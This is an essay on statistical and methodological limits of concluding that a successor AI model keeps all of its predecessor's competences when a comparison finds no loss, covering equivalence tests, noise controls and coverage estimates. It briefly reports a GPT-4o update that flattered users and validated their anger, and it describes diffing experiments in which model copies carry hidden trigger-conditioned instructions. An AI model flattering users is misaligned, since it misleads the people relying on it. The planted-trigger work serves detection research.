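# Inferring preserved competence when a comparison of two AI models finds no loss

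## What the inference claims and what it rests on

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, replace them every few months. Before the switch, somebody usually compares the old and new models, and sometimes finds nothing that the new one does worse. The comparison covers only the tasks it included, so anyone who concludes from it that the new model can do everything the old one could is going beyond the evidence.

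Developers do reason this way. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions of its programming product, Claude Code, to keep answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff had tested the line for several weeks and seen "no regressions in the set of evaluations we ran". After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the line on April 20. The change was to a product rather than to the models themselves, but it involved the same inference from finding no loss in tests to there being no loss.

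The older model is the predecessor, or A, and its replacement is the successor, or B. A competence is a reliable ability to do some kind of task well. It differs from a style, such as giving long answers or using many tables, and from a tendency, such as flattering the user.

### Successors and comparisons

Some successors start from the predecessor's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for example, describes continued training from the last version of V3.1, with one change to the architecture. Such a successor starts with everything its predecessor had but can lose some of it during further training. *GLM-5* (2026) warns that training for one objective after another can erode abilities the model acquired earlier.

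When B is distilled from A, A acts as the teacher. It supplies its probabilities for each next word, and training moves B's probabilities towards them. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), skills transferred much better than facts. Four student models reached over 95% exact answers on a skill learned from the teacher, but never got much past 30% when the answers depended on facts that only the teacher knew.

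The third kind is a model trained from scratch. It inherits none of A's weights and shares with A only the data and methods its developers reuse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, reports a new architecture and a new training run on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

In practice, the kinds overlap. DeepSeek finished V4 by training separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilling them into one model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model, so an updated GPT-4o may have been trained from the same base model as the previous version rather than from the previous version itself.

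The most familiar comparison uses fixed benchmarks. Both models answer the same questions, and the developers compare the scores. Benchmarks take few resources to run and are easy to repeat, but they measure only what their designers thought to test.

An open-ended comparison of outputs looks for differences between models without specifying beforehand what they might be. This is called model diffing. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They had another language model note how each pair of answers differed, then grouped the notes into general statements such as "Model A does X more". OpenAI's "vibe checks" are a human version, in which experienced staff spend time with a new model to get a feel for it.

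Researchers can also compare the two models' internals. They look for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours, and check which ones changed. The methods available depend on the kind of successor. The method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) needs two saved versions of the same model, while crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models, also work on models with different architectures.

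### Competence that nobody can list

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to doubt that every competence can be listed, and so to doubt that a long enough benchmark would settle whether a model has lost any. "There are things that we know but cannot tell", Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, and his clearest example was skill. A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, or with a wrong idea of how. Medical diagnosis is similar. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student can't use the list until she has learned to apply it at the bedside, and a doctor's diagnostic ability keeps growing with practice. The expert relies on many small clues while attending to the whole they make up, and so cannot say what the clues were.

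Whether a language model can have tacit knowledge is disputed. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that it can, in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, which roughly requires an internal structure that has a describable meaning and systematically causes what the system does. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody could ever write tacit knowledge out as rules, because separate if-then rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously together. This argument comes from one preprint, and Polanyi himself allowed that motion studies can identify some elements of a skill after the fact. The question about A and B doesn't depend on who is right, because an evaluator still has to suspect that a competence exists and then think of a task that uses it, and can fail at either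 step.

Polanyi's point doesn't carry over directly to AI testing, however, because a skill can be testable even if the person who has it can't explain how it works. A cyclist can't explain how she cycles, but anybody can test whether she can by putting her on a bicycle. The problem for testing arises when a broad skill has a name but its parts don't.

Suppose model A has spent a year at a laboratory diagnosing failed training runs. When a run crashes or its error suddenly jumps, engineers give A the logs, and A suggests a cause and something to try. It is right often enough that they depend on it. Model B is now due to replace A. The laboratory can test B on "diagnosing failed runs", perhaps with fifty old cases. But what A did well may have been a hundred narrower things, such as connecting a jump in the error with a change of data two hours earlier, or detecting that one machine's figures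 were slightly too smooth. These unlisted competences showed only in A's work, and nobody wrote them down because nobody saw them as separate abilities.

Real training runs give some reason to think that this kind of work is hard to list. DeepSeek's engineers repeatedly saw sudden jumps in error while training V4. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the parts of the network that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and found that restarting from an earlier point helped only for a while. Two fixes worked. One chooses the routes with a slightly older copy of the weights, and the other caps the extreme values. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that why they work is still an open question. Engineers in that position could test whether a model proposes either fix, but they would struggle to write an exam covering whatever led them to the fixes.

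### What counts as a null result

A comparison of two models almost never finds literally no difference, because any two models will differ in something if one reads enough of their answers. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. No one had documented either change. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.7 as wordier than the model before it.

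A null result therefore means only that nobody judged any reported difference to be a lost competence. The models may still differ in many other ways. Because people decide which differences count as losses, their judgement is part of the measuring instrument.

Even reading a benchmark table involves this inference. When DeepSeek compares its untuned base models, it treats scores no more than 0.3 points apart as being at the same level. By that rule, the larger V4 model falls behind V3.2 on two of 24 benchmarks, dropping from 63.9 to 59.2 on BigCodeBench, a programming test, and from 92.6 to 90.9 on CMath, a mathematics test. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the new model's dominance "near-universal", which is fair enough given that it is level or better on the other 22. The table can't establish whether the BigCodeBench drop is a lost competence. Someone who needs that sort of programming might think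 it is, while someone else could attribute the drop to a quirk of the benchmark, since the score on HumanEval, another programming test, rose from 62.8 to 76.8.

Open-ended comparisons leave even more to judgement. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate each difference for "interestingness" on a scale of 1 to 5 and told them to mark down purely stylistic differences. Comparing the models' internals can produce thousands of features found in only one of them, and a person, or a model in their place, has to sort through these features. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) acknowledges that only a small fraction of them may correspond to behaviour that matters.

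### The argument and four ways it fails

The inference about any single competence uses "null" in that sense. A probe is one input or task that both models receive.

1. A had the competence.
2. At least one probe exercised it.
3. If B had lost the competence, that probe would have produced a difference that the comparison registered.
4. Whoever read the results would have judged that difference to be a lost competence and reported it.
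5. Nobody reported a lost competence.

Therefore B still has the competence.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But the laboratory directly observes only the fifth. It needs other support for the remaining four, and for an unlisted competence it can't simply point to the probe that makes the second premise true. To conclude that B can do everything A could, the laboratory needs the premises to hold for every competence A had.

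The second premise fails when no probe tests the competence. Kempf and colleagues encountered this problem with a version of Google's Gemma model whose extra training had taught it to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. Neither of their two diffing methods found the assumption. When they rechecked the 1,000 prompts, they found that only a few could have brought it out, and that even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently. The assumption was an added tendency, but a missing ability can go undetected in the same way. In the hypothetical laboratory, the fifty old cases might all be runs that crashed, while A's talent was for runs that went slowly wrong.

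A test can also exercise a weakened competence without the comparison showing the loss. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that serve Claude to users made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the final answer is still right and the score doesn't change. But the earlier tests also may not always have run on the faulty systems, since the first bug initially affected only about 0.8% of requests to one model, and the company later decided to run its evaluations continuously on the live systems.

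Sometimes people notice a loss and accept it. Before OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because formal evaluations looked good and trial users liked the model, but began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company later called the launch the wrong decision. Flattery is a tendency, so this case illustrates an overruled warning more than a lost competence. A change to Claude Code that lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers is a closer match. Anthropic had measured "slightly lower intelligence" in its own tests, accepted it in exchange for speed, and reversed the change about a month later when users objected.

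The last possibility is that A never had the competence. Perhaps the engineers quietly corrected A's diagnoses before acting on them, or most of the failed runs would have recovered after a restart. The comparison would then be correct to find no loss, but the laboratory would still trust B with work that neither model can do. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a general reason to take this possibility seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that much of the apparent progress of language models reflects human discourse that people have written down and formalised, so the intelligence lies with the humans. One can suspect this of a particular model that has worked for a year among experts without accepting it about language models in general.

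Only A's own record can support the first premise. The remaining uncertainty depends on three quantities. Coverage, *c*, is the probability that at least one probe exercises the competence. Sensitivity, *d*, is the probability that a real loss is reported, given that the probes exercised the competence. Losses that nobody noticed and losses that somebody noticed but dismissed both lower *d*, since neither kind is reported.

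The base rate of loss, *p*, is the probability, before any comparison is run, that a successor of this kind has lost the competence. It is not part of the five premises, but it matters when they are only probable, because a finding of no loss then leaves more doubt if losses are common than if they are rare. A model can lose abilities while improving overall. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a round of training in which a model improved in knowledge, coding and reasoning but lost useful conventions on six benchmarks. In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), which covers training runs in five domains, the best version from a run failed many tasks that earlier versions in that run had solved.

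## Stating "no difference found" as a claim that can fail

The laboratory observes only that nobody reported a lost competence, which could also happen after a careless comparison on ten questions. A null result is evidence that B kept A's abilities only if the comparison could have detected a loss. Medical statisticians faced this problem earlier, because doctors often want to know whether a new treatment works as well as the standard one.

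### Absence of evidence

Researchers usually test for a difference by asking how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. If it would do so more than 5% of the time, they call the result "not significant". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling trials with such results "negative", because the word suggests that they have shown there is no difference, when usually they have only failed to show one.

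One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount, a trial that small had only a 5% chance of a significant result. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Yet the trial's 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data, included gaps in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

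Repeating small trials doesn't help if people read each one separately. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks showed a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors recognized the main drug's value.

A loss can also be missed on some benchmarks and show up only when results are pooled. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama model with a version that does part of its arithmetic at lower precision. The lower-precision version was no worse on a few of the benchmarks and slightly better on one. But pooled over about 25,000 questions, it scored 0.79 points lower. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a drop at least that large less than twice in 100,000 tries.

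With enough questions, the opposite mistake becomes possible, because even a trivial difference is statistically significant. In *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, four models had a detectable gap between the two languages, but none of the gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and the benchmark's chosen tolerance was 10. So the laboratory can't use a significance test alone to determine whether B is close enough to A.

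### Margins and the two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the models differ by more than the equivalence margin, the largest loss that would still count as "preserved". Equivalence can be claimed only if the data reject that assumption. A non-inferiority test checks only whether B is worse by more than the margin, so B can be better by any amount.

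The usual method is called two one-sided tests, and *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) writes it out in full. When answers are simply right or wrong, it goes like this:

1. Choose the margin *m* before seeing any results.
2. Give both models the same items and subtract A's score from B's. Call the difference *d*.
3. Work out the standard error of *d*, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces.
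4. Test the hypothesis that B is worse by *m* or more. Divide *d* + *m* by the standard error, and reject the hypothesis if the result is above 1.645.
5. Test the hypothesis that B is better by *m* or more. Divide *m* − *d* by the standard error and apply the same threshold.
6. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests reject, and report the larger of the two p-values.

A shortcut that always gives the same result is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval, which runs 1.645 standard errors either side of *d*, lies between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. For non-inferiority, step 4 is enough.

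Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because a small change in it can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of small language models on their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Anyone who picks the margin after seeing the intervals can therefore pick one that gives the answer they want. *PRISM* (2026) rightly labels its test with a 7-point margin exploratory, because a reviewer suggested that margin after the results were in.

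Developers rarely set a margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one whose weights take up less memory, performs as well as the original. None gave a numerical margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six quoted a result the developers had already measured. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and thinks several are very probably correct, but readers have no standard to check them against.

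A laboratory that can't agree on a margin can instead report the tightest margin that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. Readers can then decide whether that margin is tight enough for them.

### Equal scores and lost items

Suppose A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly. B misses 60 items that A answered correctly, but correctly answers 60 that A missed.

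| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 140 |

The difference in score is 0. Its standard error depends only on the items where the models disagree, because the others cancel out. With *b* items lost and *c* gained out of *n*, Kübler and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*. Here that is √120 / 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the 90% interval is about plus or minus 1.8 points. Both tests give 1.83, which is above 1.645, so B passes a 2-point margin. Treating the two scores as independent would have widened the interval to plus or minus 2.9 points, and B would have failed.

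B only just passes. If it had lost 61 items and gained 59, the interval would have extended slightly past 2 points. By Singh's formula for the number of items such a test needs, two equally accurate models with this rate of disagreement need 1,855 items for an 80% chance of passing. The formula accounts for chance error in one direction only, so 1,855 is suitable for a non-inferiority test. An 80% chance of passing both tests requires about 2,570 items.

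A bigger test would settle whether the scores are close, but B has still failed 60 (7.5%) of the 800 items that A got right. The margin limited only the net change, and gains on other items offset these losses. The items aren't interchangeable, though. As Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another.

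The figures in the example are typical. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one benchmark or part of one. At the median, 12% of items changed between right and wrong, while the score moved by 2.2 points. The two scores were equal in 145 comparisons, and in 128 of those the models still got different items right. A compressed copy is meant to behave like the original, so a successor with new training probably differs from its predecessor on even more items.

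Kübler and colleagues are warier of counting changed items. One of their compressed models changed its result on 8.71% of items while its score hardly moved, and they think raising an alarm over this might well be a mistake. They want to know whether overall accuracy fell, so losses and gains that balance are harmless for their purpose. The laboratory can't let gains cancel losses, because it wants to know whether each of A's competences survived. Still, Kübler and colleagues are right to be cautious, because some of the 60 lost items may not be real losses.

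### Running A against itself

A language model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to zero. In theory, that setting makes the model always give the same answer, but tiny rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system is handling, and they occasionally change an answer.

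In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems at temperature zero. The model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six. In a further test, sending requests one at a time instead of 64 at once cut changed results from 16 to 4, so handling requests together was the main cause of the changes but not the only one.

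The remedy is to run A twice and count the items lost between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this kind of control to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Its control was to retrain the model with a different random seed, which introduced roughly twice as much error as the choice of test items. Retraining matters when the question is whether a training method causes losses. The laboratory is deciding about one particular B, so the right comparison is a second run of A.

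Suppose the second run of A misses 40 of the 800 items it originally got right. Then only about 20 of B's 60 losses can be attributed to the change of model, or 2.5% of the 800 instead of 7.5%. The difference between two counts of this size has a standard error of about ten items, so the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 40.

Subtraction doesn't identify the 20 items either. To find them, the laboratory has to try each item many times on both models and compare success rates. When Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem, the nine apparent losses fell to one and the six apparent gains fell to zero. Real losses still showed clearly with this method. Models given further training lost between 88 and 106 of 1,163 problems, compared with 8 for an unchanged copy. The problems were chosen because the model sometimes solved them and sometimes failed, so these rates don't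 apply to ordinary work.

The laboratory can't take its control from someone else's tests, because the amount of noise differs so much between models and tasks. When Kübler and colleagues repeated a run of their Llama model, 1.31% of items changed. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 coding tasks changed between two runs at temperature zero. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran several models twice on 294 items, and the number of changes ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. One rerun may not be enough even for a single model. Xu and colleagues repeated their two-run comparison three times, and the share of changed problems was 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5%.

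Marking also adds noise. Many evaluations use another language model as the judge, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges change between 0.13% and 10% of their verdicts when asked again, depending on the judge. Rule-based marking can distort the comparison more if the rules differ between the two runs. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, the share of the same responses marked correct rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The second run of A therefore needs exactly the same marking as B.

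Running A against itself shows how many losses the comparison finds when nothing has changed. Testing whether it would detect a real loss requires a positive control, such as a copy of A with an ability deliberately removed.

### When there are no losses to count

Sometimes B fails none of the tasks that A could do. The natural estimate of the loss rate is then zero, but the true rate could be higher. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or serious complication. The rule, which the statistician James Hanley had set out in 1983, says that if an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

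If B has lost a fraction *r* of the tasks in some population, the chance that *n* independent tasks include none of the lost ones is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *r* that remains plausible after a clean result, which is close to 3/*n* for *n* above about 30. No losses in 300 probes therefore puts an upper limit of 1% on the loss rate, while the laboratory's fifty old cases would give a limit of 6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which nobody had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

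These limits are worst cases, so the laboratory shouldn't read 1% as its best guess. They also depend on the probes being independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten old cases make 300 prompts, but they are much closer to ten independent probes than to 300. The limit holds only for the population the laboratory sampled.

Noise makes it hard to get a result with no losses. If A fails 5% of its earlier successes on a second run, 300 probes will produce about 15 apparent losses even when B is just as good. The laboratory can avoid this by giving B several attempts at each task before counting it as lost. The rule of three then applies to the attempts as well. Xu and colleagues note that no successes in 128 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3%, so B may still sometimes succeed at a task it failed on every attempt.

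### A margin for abilities nobody has named

The laboratory can set a margin directly on a named competence, for example by deciding that B may be at most 2 points worse than A at translating contracts. It can't do that for an unlisted competence, because nobody knows what to set the margin on.

The laboratory can name a population of tasks in which A used its unlisted competences, and set the margin on the rate of loss across that population. One such population is every failed run that engineers gave to A between January and June. The laboratory can draw tasks from it at random without knowing which competences each task needs.

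But such a margin limits only the average loss. Suppose A's skill at diagnosis consists of a hundred narrower competences, each needed for one task in a hundred. B could then lose five of them completely and still be within a 5% margin. A tighter margin helps, but halving it takes four times as many items.

The earlier example shows how to test such a margin. B failed 7.5% of the tasks that A had got right, and A failed 5% of them on its second run, so B's extra loss is 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is at most 1.25 points, which puts the upper end of the 90% interval at about 4.6 points. B therefore passes if the laboratory had set the margin at 5 points beforehand, but fails if it had set it at 3.

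Singh wants anyone who claims equivalence to publish the result for every item as well, so that others can redo the sums. In a report, the claim itself can fit into one sentence:

> We drew 1,000 tasks at random from those that engineers gave to A between January and June 2026. A got 800 of them right on its first run. Of those 800, B failed 60 and a second run of A failed 40. B's extra loss was 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% upper limit of 4.6, which is inside the 5-point margin we fixed beforehand. We used a one-sided non-inferiority test on paired items and marked every run the same way. We make no claim about other kinds of task.

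## Whether the probes reach the competence

A random sample of A's logged tasks supports a claim about tasks of that kind, but it can still miss a competence that only a few of them required. Coverage, *c*, is the chance that the sample exercises the competence. A probe exercises a competence only if a model without it would tend to do worse on that probe. For example, asking why bicycles stay upright is a poor test of whether someone can ride, because a person who can't ride might still answer perfectly.

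### How many probes it takes

Suppose that a share *q* of the probe distribution exercises the competence, and that the laboratory draws *n* probes from it independently. Each probe misses the competence with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance that at least one reaches it is

*c* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one probe in 10,000 exercises the competence, 5,000 probes have a 39% chance of including at least one that does, and 30,000 have a 95% chance. The 1,000 chatbot prompts that Kempf and colleagues used would have a chance of slightly less than 10%. The rule of three also applies here. A 95% chance requires about 3/*q* probes, where *q* is the fraction of probes that exercise the competence.

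Even 95% coverage may not be enough to detect a loss, because 30,000 probes would include only about three relevant ones. Suppose A succeeds at 90% of tasks of this kind and B at only 60%. B would still get all three right 22% of the time, and A would fail at least one of them 27% of the time, so neither a perfect result nor a single failure would be strong evidence about whether B is worse. The three are also hard to find among the rest. If A gets 24,000 of the 30,000 right and fails 5% of those on a second run, as in the earlier example, the laboratory would count 1,200 lost items before testing B, and a few real losses in B would not stand out. The laboratory would have to draw about 157,000 probes to be 95% sure of including at least ten relevant ones.

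Reaching everything A could do is harder still. In the earlier case, A's skill at diagnosis consists of a hundred narrower competences, each needed for one task in a hundred. A sample of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of reaching any particular one of them. But on average it misses about five of the hundred, and the chance that it reaches all of them is below 1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 760 tasks.

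If *q* is zero, coverage is zero no matter how many probes the laboratory uses. This happens, for example, when a competence shows only over a long exchange and every probe is a single question. The comparison could then detect the loss only if the loss also damaged an ability that the probes reach.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

The formula requires *q*, which nobody knows for an unlisted competence. But the laboratory can use the Good-Turing method to estimate how much of a population its sample has missed. The laboratory sorts the sample into categories, counts the categories that appear exactly once, and divides that count, *f*₁, by the sample size, *n*. The result, *f*₁/*n*, is the approximate probability that the next draw will belong to a category that hasn't appeared yet.

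This works because the next draw is in almost the same position as an item removed at random from the sample. With probability *f*₁/*n*, the removed item was the only one of its kind, so it would have been new to somebody who had seen only the others. Algebra also gives the coverage formula. If category *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population, the expected unseen share after *n* draws is the sum of *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)ⁿ over all categories. The expected value of *f*₁/*n* is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which makes hardly any difference in a large sample.

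Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, or how much risk could remain when the fuzzer found nothing. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

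Böhme proposed treating software testing like a survey of insects in a rain forest. Each input is an individual insect, and its species is what the program does with it, such as which part of the code runs. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will produce behaviour nobody has seen. If the fuzzer has found no errors, this is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would count as a new species.

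An older objection is that software gives testers no grounds for extrapolating. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, but as John Rushby argued in 1992, a program may handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one. Böhme replies that the species estimates don't assume continuity. Somebody can still write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches, but he thinks typical programs aren't like that. In support, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports the results of fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of random sampling.

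The laboratory could apply the method to A's logs. Suppose it sorts 300 failed runs by cause and finds 30 causes that appear once and nine that appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate is 30/300, so about 10% of future failures will have causes that the sample doesn't include. Another formula that Böhme takes from ecology estimates the number of unseen causes as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of causes that appear once and *f*₂ the number that appear twice. This gives 900/18, or 50. His formulas for extending a survey predict that another 300 runs would reveal about 23 of these 50 causes and reduce the unseen share of failures to about 5.5%. The laboratory can then decide whether the extra runs are worth the engineers' time.

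The 10% is of little use as a bound on B's losses, because a clean result on the 300 tasks already gives a limit of 1% by the rule of three. But that limit covers only B's average loss. The comparison did not test about 50 causes of failure, and avoiding any one of them might require a separate competence.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the runs. If they use only three categories, such as hardware, data and code, each will soon appear many times and the estimate will fall to zero. A's ability to connect an error with a data change two hours earlier would then be hidden within the "data" category. Fuzzing has the same weakness, as Böhme points out, because its guarantees cover only the kinds of vulnerability that the checking software can recognise. For unlisted competences, the engineers can at best sort tasks by something visible, such as the cause of the failure,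 and hope that these categories match the competences closely enough.

A low estimate also applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample. Böhme counts only species within the fuzzer's search space, so inputs that the fuzzer can never generate don't enter the calculation. If the laboratory samples ordinary chatbot conversations until new topics almost stop appearing, it has learned that it has seen most of what people ask chatbots, but it has learned nothing about failed training runs.

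### Where the probes come from

The source of the probes can therefore matter much more than their number. If one in 100 of A's tasks needs a competence, but only one in 100,000 chatbot prompts does, 300 logged tasks cover that competence as well as 300,000 prompts.

Public benchmarks come with answers and other models' past scores, but they include an unlisted competence only by accident. Kempf and colleagues used generic chat data from WildChat, a collection of conversations that covers many topics without targeting any particular difference. WildChat is a good source for finding changes that affect ordinary conversation, such as the greater use of tables, but people rarely ask a chatbot to explain, for example, why a machine's figures are slightly too smooth.

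Logs of A's real work are the best source for unlisted competences, because a competence that A used in one task in a hundred will appear in about one logged task in a hundred. The Good-Turing estimate is also more useful when computed from these logs, because it then describes the work that B is about to take over, provided next year's work resembles last year's.

Rare emergencies are the most serious gap. If A helped save a failing run twice in a year, a random sample of 300 tasks from several thousand probably contains neither case, even though the engineers may value that help more than anything else A did. The laboratory can add every known emergency to the sample and report those results separately, but with only two cases it can hardly detect anything less than a total loss.

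The logs also contain advice that nobody could judge at the time. Suppose A recommended changing the mixture of training data, and the engineers learned only four months later whether this had helped. The outcomes of recent tasks like this aren't known yet, so the laboratory has to test B on older ones. Even then, it knows only the outcomes of advice that the engineers followed. If B recommends something else, nobody can judge that recommendation without running another experiment.

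Other gaps are easier to overlook. Engineers may have stopped giving A some kinds of task after a few failures, and may never have tried others that it could have done. Replaying a long session gives B the questions and intermediate steps that A produced, so the test shows whether B can continue A's work but not whether B would have asked the same questions. If B was trained on the logs, B may have memorized the answers, so the laboratory should keep some logs out of training.

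### Google DeepMind's diffing agents

A laboratory can have a model invent probes instead of collecting them. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that look for differences between two other models. These agents are language models that work through a task in several steps using tools. The post probably dates from the first half of 2026, because it cites the February 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues and is older than a post about a June paper on the page that lists Josh Engels's posts. The argument for using an agent is that a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, while an agent can follow up on something odd it notices.

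The team ran its agent 50 times on each pair of models, starting each run from a different seed prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the seeds after being asked for short, varied requests of the kind users make. They include a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday and a question about boiling an egg. In each run, the agent had up to ten turns. It could send its own prompts to both models and ask for up to five answers at a time from each, but it could not see the models' reasoning. The team told it to explore well beyond the seed, to assume the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise, and to test any suspected difference on new prompts. At the end of each run, the agent either reported one difference or said it had found none.

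As a first check, the team gave the agent two identical models, so any difference it reported would be a false alarm. Like running A against itself, this check measures only false alarms. The rate was generally low, though the team thought that having separate agents suggest and verify differences could reduce it further.

To measure misses, the team planted differences. It gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French, but only when the prompt met some condition, the trigger. Another model decided whether each prompt met it. There were seven triggers, and they differed in how many of the 50 seeds met them:

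- written in English (50)
- under 30 words long (50)
- a direct command (34)
- contains a number (22)
- has quotation marks around some text (6)
- mentions an animal (4)
- contains spelling errors (0)

The team expected the rarer triggers to be harder, because the agent would have to come up with suitable prompts by itself. A finding scored half a point for naming the trigger and half a point for naming the behaviour, with a quarter point for either if the agent described only a narrower version of it. The team illustrated the scoring with findings such as these:

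| Trigger | Seeds that met it | Planted behaviour | What the agent reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 words | 50 of 50 | Reply in French | French answers to short prompts only | 1.0 |
| Written in English | 50 of 50 | Use British English | British English whenever the model writes text | 0.75 |
| Quotation marks | 6 of 50 | Never use the letter "e" | No "e" when the prompt has quotation marks | 1.0 |
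| Mentions an animal | 4 of 50 | Use the opposite Python indentation | Different indentation, with no trigger named | 0.5 |
| Spelling errors | 0 of 50 | Use British English | Different answers to "Are you Gemini?" | 0 |

These are single findings, so the table can't show that scores fall as triggers get rarer. The success with quotation marks does show that an agent can work out a condition that only six seeds met. In the spelling example, the agent could see the change only by misspelling a prompt, and it reported something unrelated. Overall, the agent was much better at identifying what behaviour had changed than what triggered it. Google DeepMind warns that this may only reflect the triggers and behaviours it chose.

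The indentation example comes from another experiment, which used subtler changes, such as making answers about 10% longer than usual. That experiment also included an agent that could question only the altered model, and the agent that could compare two models almost always did better. Most of these planted changes are easy to see with the right prompt, and all of them are changes of style, so they are a fairly easy test of whether the method can detect a lost ability. Deliberately removing an ability would be a more direct test.

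On real pairs of models, the agent produced nearly 50 findings per pair, and the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting. Several of these concerned habits. Asked for a story about somebody brave in a given profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both sex and name. Other differences were in competence. The newer model could write a text of exactly 37 words, and the older one often couldn't. So such an agent can find a difference in ability that it wasn't told to look for, at least when the difference is large and a short prompt can reveal it.

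The most instructive result for coverage is the failure of the team's agent on the version of Gemma that assumes the user is female. Kempf and colleagues had also failed with this model. The agent did not report the assumption, but it did find that the altered model wrote shorter answers, left out the reminder that it was an AI when safety was at stake, gave only the final answer to logic puzzles, and failed to format text even when told to. The team checked several of these differences, and they seemed to be real.

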